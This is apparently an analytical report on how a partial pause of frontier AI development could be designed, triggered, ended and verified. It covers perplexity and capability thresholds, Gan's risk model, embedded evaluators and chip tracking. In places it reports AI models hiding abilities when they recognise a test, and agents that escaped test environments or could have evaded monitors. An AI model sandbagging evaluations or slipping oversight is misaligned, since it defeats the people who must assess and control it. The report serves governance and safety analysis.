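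Not knowing the minimum makes it hard to choose a limit. If the minimum were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would have removed half of its avoidable error, and a further improvement of only 0.05 would remove half of the rest. Small improvements near the minimum could therefore bring large gains in ability, so a limit of 0.65 might allow much more capable models than a limit of 0.70.

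### The tokeniser objection

Davidmanheim argued that companies are hard to compare because they use different tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens. He says Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict on average, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit.

Suppose two equally good models read the same text. The first company's tokeniser cuts it into 250,000 tokens, and its model scores 0.80. The second company's cuts it into 330,000 tokens, and its model scores about 0.61. Multiplying the average error by the number of tokens gives the total error:

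250,000 × 0.80 = 200,000

330,000 × 0.606 ≈ 200,000

The models predict the text equally well, but a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company.

Dividing the total error by a measure of the text that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as its length in bytes, solves this problem. If the text is a million bytes long, both models score 0.20 per byte. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested using bits per byte after publishing a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base model. According to thezvi, that score was directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

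Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied to the objection by saying that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, but Davidmanheim still objects that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

The choice of text can also bias the measurement. Newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code might exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this by measuring models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. Scores on the three types of text correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the type used.

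### Gaming the score and improving models by other means

Companies normally want their models to have low perplexity, but a limit based on perplexity would give them a reason to raise it. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily do this without much harm to the abilities it cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

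A company could cheat less obviously. Suppose a model's true score is 0.66, and the company makes it assign a probability about 150 times too low to one token in every hundred, perhaps an unimportant punctuation mark. Each such token adds about 5 to the total error, so the average rises by 0.05 to 0.71. The model now passes a limit of 0.70 and is hardly worse at anything. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivially easy, but thinks that most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate. An assessor could make cheating harder by keeping the text secret and changing it often.

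A company could also obey the limit honestly and still improve its models, perhaps greatly, through post-training. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have done little to prevent that progress.

Ivanov estimated this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and tokeniser-adjusted perplexity. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about 52% of that progress would have continued at a fixed perplexity (95% confidence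 interval 35% to 75%).

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not carry over, especially if a limit leaves post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve models. Companies would then put more money and staff into both, so progress might slow by less than half.

### Thresholds for tested capability

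The last of Amodei's five principles calls for capability thresholds, which he prefers to compute caps. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, according to Diario TI, but Amodei suggests no values for them. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a model that reached a threshold would have to meet matching standards for both safety and security.

This preference fits Amodei's view that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. A cap on compute would stop careful and careless developers at the same point. Under Amodei's rule, a developer could keep going if its safety work kept up. The rule would also suit Anthropic commercially if the company expects to meet the standards sooner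 than its rivals.

An agency could still use compute to decide which models to test. Amodei's June 2026 plan worked this way, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block deployment. Anthropic asked for this blocking power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, but warned against overly broad regulation. If crossing the threshold only triggers a test, the regulator can set it low enough to cover many efficient or distilled models, because the developer of a harmless model would lose only the time and money spent on testing.

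A capability test has a serious timing problem, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. By then they have spent the money for training, and a thief can steal the weights. Testing partly trained versions would help, although some abilities appear only after post-training.

The results are also uncertain. Suppose an agency sets its threshold at success in half of 200 simulated break-ins, and a model succeeds in 96, or 48%. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could easily be above the threshold. Different instructions or better software tools might also raise its score. The agency would therefore need to set the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous.

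Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, and a model that recognizes a test might distort the result by behaving unusually well or hiding an ability. Tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. There is good reason to measure perplexity as well, because it would at least reveal a general advance that specific tests had missed.

### Company size and small firms

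Amodei wants his proposed law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier and, according to Diario TI, would leave out smaller ones. Few companies can afford a frontier training run, and a start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists would gain little from hiring lawyers to prove it is exempt.

Lawmakers need a more exact criterion than "near the frontier". SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by moving its training to a small subsidiary.

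Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would miss a company like that even if it trained the most capable model. Spending on AI development is a better measure, if it includes rented chips as well as owned ones. But a fixed sum buys more computing power each year, so a spending limit becomes less effective over time, much as a compute threshold does. A small company with unusually good algorithms could also build a dangerous model while spending less than the limit.

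A relative rule, such as one covering any company less than six months behind the leader, would adjust automatically. If the leaders paused, the rule would extend to the companies behind them as they caught up. The designer would then have to decide whether a newly covered company must stop where it is or may continue to the leader's level. Making it stop would preserve the leaders' advantage, while letting it continue would allow more companies to hold the most dangerous kind of model then available.

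### Breakout time

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its promises. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted systems to one that could escape human control or help individuals carry out mass killings.

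AI models help to build their successors, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help a country enrich more. The last steps towards dangerous AI may therefore take the least time, and a line based on breakout time allows for this. Suppose a dangerous system is at level 100, and moving from level 50 to level 60 takes ten months. The table compares a team that also takes ten months for each later step of ten levels with a team that takes 20% less time for each step than for the one before.

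| Most capable permitted system | Months to reach danger at a steady pace | Months if each step takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Level 50 | 50 | 34 |
| Level 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Level 70 | 30 | 16 |
| Level 80 | 20 | 9 |
| Level 90 | 10 | 4 |

A government that wanted two years' warning could permit systems up to level 75 if research did not speed up, but only up to level 60 if it sped up as in the last column.

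At least one advocate wants a breakout time of two to three years, because the estimates are so rough that an estimated three years might turn out to be one. A government could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips any one company holds, which would let it permit somewhat more capable models. If somebody published a better algorithm, the government would have to tighten the limit on either chips or model capability. It might even have to withdraw existing models, and the same advocate favors destroying the weights of some of the strongest models of 2026.

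Inspectors could estimate Iran's breakout time by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium. Nobody can do the same for AI, because nobody knows what level is dangerous or how quickly a secret team would progress. A company also couldn't use breakout time to check whether its next training run was legal. Breakout time is therefore more useful to the people who set a limit on compute or capability than to the companies that must obey it, because it is a reason to set the limit well below the dangerous level.

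### Narrow scientific AI

Most people who want a pause on general-purpose models don't want to stop a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A high compute threshold exempts nearly all such programs because they use little compute, but a low one may not. The company EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its protein model ESM3, slightly more than the limit in the MIRI draft, so a similar model would need an exemption. The EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so they wouldn't cover a program that handled only proteins, however much compute it used.

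A narrow model can still be dangerous. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected the fear that somebody could use such a model to design a pathogen. Whether a pause should cover these models depends on its purpose. A protein model matters little if the aim is to keep control of AI systems that act on their own, but it may matter more than a chatbot if the aim is to prevent biological attacks.

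A company's own description of its model is also an unreliable basis for an exemption. A company could describe a coding model as narrow, even though the model can do much of the work of building its successor. It would be safer to base exemptions on what went into a model's training and what the model can do. A protein model would then lose its exemption if it could also write software.

### Open-weight models

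None of the first four measures depends on whether a developer publishes its model's weights, so a covered company couldn't avoid a pause on training by promising to publish them. However, an uncovered company could still publish a distilled or unusually efficient model, and everyone else could then build on it.

Those designing a pause must also decide whether someone who downloads a published model and trains it further counts as a developer. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act generally treat a person as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so almost every hobbyist and university would be exempt. But removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that compute. A partial pause that aims only to slow the growth of capability could reasonably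 ignore such changes, but one that aims to prevent misuse would have to stop the original developer from publishing the weights.

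## Setting what starts the pause, how long it lasts and what ends it

A pause can start on a fixed date, when a model fails a safety evaluation, or when a measured quantity such as training compute crosses a threshold. It can end after a fixed term, when developers reach a safety milestone, or when a regulator decides that work may resume. Any start can go with any ending. The 2023 letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months. Amodei's waiting period would start with each much more capable model and run for a fixed term that an agency could extend. Pachocki's limits would start when a model reaches a set perplexity score and end at a milestone in understanding and monitoring models.

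### Choosing the trigger

A date is the easiest trigger to check, and using one doesn't require any company to admit that its model is dangerous. But a date isn't tied to how dangerous models are, so the pause may come too early to be useful, as Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have. Companies can also rush to finish large training runs before the date.

A failed evaluation is a much more direct sign of danger than crossing a threshold in compute or perplexity, and nobody has to stop if models turn out to be harmless, but the result comes late. A company can see a compute or perplexity threshold coming and plan other work for its staff and chips, though such a threshold will also stop some harmless models.

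One of the first detailed schemes for a pause triggered by evaluations came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, in September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
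3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume the paused work once they reach a safety threshold.

Unlike the 2023 letter, the scheme would also restrict customers' access to similar models already on the market, so participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private.

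How far a pause extends depends on which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria, but leave the choice to later research. One failed test might stop a single project under a narrow definition, or every frontier developer under a broad one, since their models have much in common.

Alaga and Schuett suggest a higher standard for resuming development than for continuing without a pause. Suppose a model fails if it succeeds in more than half of a set of simulated break-ins. If the same threshold applied to resuming, the developer could train the model down to 49%, resume, and fail again within weeks. Requiring a success rate of at most 30% on a wider range of tests would make this less likely. The paper gives no such figures, and without them a company can't tell what it would be agreeing to. In a survey of 51 experts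 that the paper cites, 93% thought that laboratories should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but agreeing is easy while nobody has defined the phrase.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who decides when work resumes. In a voluntary pause, each developer decides for itself. If the developers have signed a contract, they decide together. In the other two versions, the decision is made by an auditor that they all employ or, if the law requires the pause, by a regulator. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising because it seems both useful and achievable. They worry that in a variant with several auditors, a lagging company might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

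### Designing the ending in advance

Past treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none that listed the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. This omission does little harm in a ban on biological weapons, because nobody expects those weapons to become safe. But most people who propose limits on AI expect to lift them eventually and benefit from the technology.

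Finke gives two reasons for deciding early how a pause will end. First, governments may change their minds about AI quickly, so they will hesitate to sign an agreement with no plausible way out, and may cheat if they do sign. Second, the condition for ending the pause has to withstand pressure from both sides, because companies will try to meet it whether or not the danger has fallen, and opponents of AI may try to prolong a pause that is no longer needed.

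He grades several possible exit conditions on accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, and on sovereignty, meaning how much freedom it leaves each country.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
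| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

A fixed term is simple, but companies that expect the agreement to lapse can use the time to prepare for a burst of development. A pause could instead end after a period without incidents, but the absence of incidents is little evidence about stronger models not yet built, and someone could stage an incident to prolong the pause.

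Progress in safety would be the best condition for ending a pause if anyone could define it. One of Finke's examples shows the difficulty. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A milestone based on the paid testers' results would have let work resume even though people could still make the system produce harmful output.

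Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits first and working out the definition while they are in force. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member countries would have to accept them, which guards against an organisation that is too strict or too lax. If the countries couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

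This arrangement favours whichever country most wants the limits to end, because that country could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that the agreement of a designated group of members might be enough. That would help if the reluctant country were outside the group, but the United States and China would probably both insist on being in it.

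Leaving the decision to a regulator avoids some of these problems, because a regulator can respond to evidence that nobody foresaw. Alaga and Schuett expect that whoever decides will need some discretion. But this discretion means a company can't predict how long it will have to wait.

### Fixing the length or fixing the risk

An economic model by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the choice between a fixed term and a safety milestone more precise. It follows an AI company that divides its growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Stronger models are more dangerous, but safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. The danger of an irreversible loss of human control, expressed as a monthly rate, is

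hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of the current strength in operation, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. A pause removes the danger of new steps while it lasts, but *h* remains because the existing model is still in use. The benefit of waiting therefore depends heavily on how fast *S* grows. Gan calls this rate the productivity of safety research, and nobody has measured it.

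Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the company obeys the rules. Many people would dispute these judgements. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5% to 10%.

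The paper compares six rules. In the worst case, safety research achieves nothing at all:

| Rule | What the company must do | Chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and safety | Rises by 5 points |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | Stop both kinds of research for a year | Falls by 5 points if the pause starts at once, rises if it starts after month 13 |
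| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | Stop capability research for a year | The same |
| Lag on research models | Use only older models for capability research | Rises by 17 points |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety | Does not change |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down enough to keep the monthly hazard below a limit | The company can never reach the final model without breaking the limit |

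The floors and the lag do badly here because they make the company spend more time with dangerous models without any benefit. They do better when safety research works. Gan tested ten assumptions about how safety research might behave, and the compute floors reduced the chance of catastrophe under all of them, by 15 to 71 points. The pause that moves compute to safety reduced it by 21 to 68 points. The risk ceiling's effect ranged from adding 24 points to removing 74, and the lag's from adding 12 to removing 36. The risk ceiling and the lag cause most of their delay late, which helps if stronger models make safety research more productive or if the danger continues after the final model arrives.

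Pauses, floors and lags delay development by the same amount however productive safety research is, so nobody knows in advance how much danger they will leave. The ceiling fixes how much danger will remain, but the delay depends on that productivity. It is 12 months at the productivity Gan expects, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. Similarly, ending a pause after a fixed term lets companies know how long they must wait, whereas ending it at a safety milestone, if somebody can define one, lets the public know how much risk will remain.

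A regulator may not be able to promise both a ceiling on risk and a delay of no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so the company must halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months with every chip devoted to safety, and the company has 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as expected, the company won't have enough time under any rule.

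Gan offers a strategy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the expected level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes its original development path a year late. At that productivity the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for the whole 30 months. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the expected level, seven and a half months of safety research are enough, and customers lose only about 4% of the value they would have received over five years. Better evidence about whether safety research works would therefore shorten a pause and reduce what customers lose.

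The model also supports a threshold that companies reach well before the dangerous stage, even if it sometimes stops them too soon. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, because progress is fastest then. An evaluation that took six weeks to run and check would use up half of that time. Under Gan's main assumptions, a pause devoted to safety works best right at the start. Waiting until month 9 is better only if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

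### When rivals catch up

If one company pauses and its rivals don't, its lead shrinks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If only American companies paused for a year, they could lose their entire lead over Chinese models.

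The simplest reply is to keep the pause shorter than the time a rival needs to catch up. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts that time at about a year, even though it estimates the leading country's lead at only four to eight months. The difference is plausible if the rival has fewer chips and learns partly by copying the leader. But repeated pauses add up. A company with a six-month lead that paused for six weeks twice a year would lose nearly all of it in two years if its rivals never slowed down. Gan's deadline applies to every stage of development, because a rival could overtake the leader halfway even if the leader would have made up the lost time by the end.

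Another reply is to bring the rivals into the pause and let members leave if an outsider gets close. Finke proposes four months' notice because that is the least time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. If an outsider bought enough chips and started building, a member could give notice and be free to train by the time the data centre was ready. Four months would be too long if the outsider built in secret or faster than anyone has before.

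An exit clause of this kind also makes the agreement easier to abandon for other reasons. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about extraordinary events. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under a similar one, though many other members still don't recognise its departure. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That seems right, because the clause is mainly meant to reassure members about countries that haven't signed.

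### When capability jumps after the pause

Critics of the 2023 letter feared that unused chips and methods would build up and cause a sudden jump. This build-up is usually called an overhang. In Gan's scenario, a company has four times as much compute a year after it stopped and can do research about twice as fast.

Gan finds that the jump can make the world safer, because a company that moves quickly through the dangerous stages spends fewer months operating each dangerous model. A one-year pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the company waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, so the pauses in the table help even if nobody learns anything. But Gan assumes that moving twice as fast makes each month's steps exactly twice as dangerous. Gan accepts that the jump could raise the risk if engineers in a hurry also miss more faults, which would make the steps more than twice as dangerous.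 It would therefore be unwise to count on this benefit.

A better answer is to control how work resumes. In Gan's model, the company uses half its compute for capability research before the pause, but after a year's pause it needs only an eighth to return to its original pace. If better methods had also halved the compute needed for each advance, it would need only a sixteenth. Finke similarly imagines raising a limit on training compute in small steps. The disadvantage is that inspectors must keep working after the pause officially ends and revise the permitted share as methods improve.

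### The companies' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, and Anthropic began a delay in November. Their choices differed most in what triggered a pause or delay.

| | OpenAI, announced in August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the model Astra might have crossed a threshold for hacking ability | A research model gained limited access to the internet | No specific incident |
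| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Pre-training of the next flagship model |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Exit condition | Stronger safeguards, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Repairs to the flaws that security tests found | Satisfactory progress on safety |

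OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both triggers for the August pause. The threshold came from the company's own Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise it, but because the company sets its own threshold, it can also change it.

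OpenAI resumed work in stages. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company restarted some smaller training runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before attempting the largest one. It had also stopped research tasks in which frontier models could run code or use the internet. According to TechSpot, many of those involving Astra had to wait until they met new requirements for isolation, security logging and simulated attacks. An auditor could check requirements like these, but OpenAI's condition for the largest run, "more evidence of alignment", includes no threshold for how much evidence is enough.

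The September pause ended on 1 October. A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI spent the pause tightening its security. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape their test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker assurance than finding no route at all.

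The public did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October, about three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had disclosed several weaknesses found in a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

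Anthropic's delay was a precaution. Amodei stressed that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay combines a minimum term with a safety milestone, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has reached the milestone, as OpenAI did in October.

None of these pauses was long enough to create much of an overhang. If compute doubles every six months, a company's supply grows by about 4% in 11 days and 17% in six weeks. Losing ground to competitors is a more serious concern. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", and it could be a large part of Anthropic's lead when American companies are only a few months apart.

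## Checking compliance and staying within competition law

OpenAI and Anthropic each judged for themselves whether they had met their conditions for resuming work. Rivals that paused at the same time would want stronger assurance, because a company that secretly kept training could gain months on the others.

A halt to all large-scale computing would be fairly easy to check. A hundred thousand AI chips and their cooling draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, so inspectors could learn a lot from electricity use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats such a halt as a last resort, in which governments would switch off or unplug their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. But this would also stop developers from serving customers. A partial pause keeps the chips running, so inspectors have to work out what they are being used for.

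### What an inspector would need to see

| What stops | What the inspector needs | A likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| All large-scale computing | Evidence that the chips are off | Hide chips elsewhere |
| Training above a compute limit | A count of the operations in each run | Divide one run among several sites |
| Capability research | The purpose of every large job | Label the work as safety research |
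| Use of new models in AI research | A log of who used which model, and for what | Have a contractor do the work |
| Public release | The release date | Call a new model a minor update |

A pause can be narrow and still easy to check. For example, anyone with an internet connection can check whether a developer is delaying a public release. Checking is harder when permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips in the same building.

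Large pre-training runs are the easiest kind of training to recognise. Thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a few chips can serve a customer without communicating with the rest. An inspector could often tell pre-training from customer use by the traffic between chips, without reading any of the company's data. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

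To count training compute, the inspector also has to know about all the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But a hundred such clusters, linked over the internet, could reach it in about 18 days if they lost no time communicating. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent cheat might disguise the traffic.

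A waiting period for new models needs a different kind of evidence, because one forbidden request to a research assistant uses very little compute. The company would have to log every request, and an auditor could read a random sample. If a share *p* of requests break the rule, the chance of finding at least one violation among *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one request in a thousand breaks the rule, an auditor who reads 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of seeing a violation. But the auditor might not recognise it, since a request to fix a bug may look the same whether the code belongs to a safety test or to the next model's training software. It would be simpler to block capability researchers from using the new model at all and have the auditor check the list of permissions.

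According to Barnett, the monitoring needed to slow or steer AI development is largely the same as the monitoring needed to halt it. A narrower pause therefore burdens companies less but doesn't necessarily reduce the work of inspecting them. He makes an exception for governments that would accept much weaker assurance, for example by relying on companies' own reports.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan and calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare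 agreement on safety*. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

This kind of access suits a partial pause because evaluators can ask what a job is for. They can read the training schedule, interview the engineers and compare their answers with the logs. In its 11-week review of Anthropic, for example, METR could estimate how much faster the company was progressing and how much of the speedup came from AI, which it could not have learned by counting chips. However, Anthropic's redactions kept other companies from checking the conclusions.

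Amodei cites as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably restrict them or ask them to leave. In an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that the audits would be "company-controlled" until the companies settled and published the details. Other critics asked how independent the evaluators could be and who would write their standards.

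Evaluators also know only about the sites and systems they can see, so they would have trouble ruling out a secret project in rented data centres. An American non-profit's word might not persuade the Chinese government either. To rule out secret projects and persuade China, inspectors would also need to know where the chips are.

### Tracking and restricting chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" made of three kinds of measures. The first would change the hardware. Chips might have a built-in limit on operations, need a renewable licence to keep working, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. The second would trace chips from the factory to the user through a global registry, records of each change of owner, and identity checks on buyers. The third would limit supply through export controls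 and production quotas.

They compare the whole system to taxation. Lawmakers write the tax code, employers withhold tax from wages so that most people have no chance to evade it, and auditors look for the remaining evasion. An AI pause would similarly need clear rules, chips that block most violations, and inspections to find the others. A company could secretly evade the controls if there were no inspections, and inspectors would need clear rules to know what counts as a violation.

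Most of these measures are better at stopping all use of the chips than at stopping only some uses. A limit on operations applies to customers' questions and training steps alike, and an expired licence stops both. The limit on connections is more selective, because a small group of chips can serve customers but can't easily join a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the measures, especially those that require new hardware, aren't ready to use. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

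The registry faces fewer technical obstacles. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be much easier than finding those already sold. Smugglers leave few records, and governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres.

### How governments could lose the option

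Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how reversible each one is. He thinks four are reversible, including companies' political influence and a country's refusal to accept inspectors. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can find them. The other five are almost impossible to reverse:

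- Algorithms keep improving.
- A new method makes training much cheaper, or lets models gain dangerous abilities by running for longer.
- Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Somebody releases such a model.
- Somebody releases a model that can act and survive on its own.

The first of these will happen by default. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Sixteen H100s running for a year at the speed assumed above perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, about 1/450 of the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example of a frontier training run. If we ignore limits on memory, such a cluster could train an equally capable model after about five and a half years of progress at the slow end of the range, or a year and a half at the fast end, and inspectors would then have to look for equipment small enough to fit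 in a cupboard.

Once somebody trains a dangerous model, inspectors must watch everyone who might use it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a government that deleted all its copies could not prove it had done so. Barnett therefore wants to stop such models before anyone trains them, and he recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

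His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to build a directly harmful one. His regime lets people keep using existing models because he assumes that none of them meets this definition. METR's finding that AI use accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes that assumption less certain. If some 2026 models already meet the definition, a pause on training would come too late to remove the need to monitor how people use them.

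Barnett works at MIRI, which favours strict limits, and people who consider catastrophe unlikely will see less reason to keep this option open. But his argument also matters to anyone who wants a narrow pause now and the possibility of a wider one later. A pause that stops only public releases, or only the largest runs, lets algorithms keep improving. If the government later widens the pause, it may be much harder to enforce than a wide pause would have been at the start.

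### Why rivals can't simply agree to pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts use two tests. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", so the court doesn't ask whether they did any good. The court judges others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

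An agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output, because customers would wait longer for better models. If a court saw the agreement only as an output restriction, the firm doubts that any safety argument would make it lawful. Judges would assess companies differently if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own development schedule.

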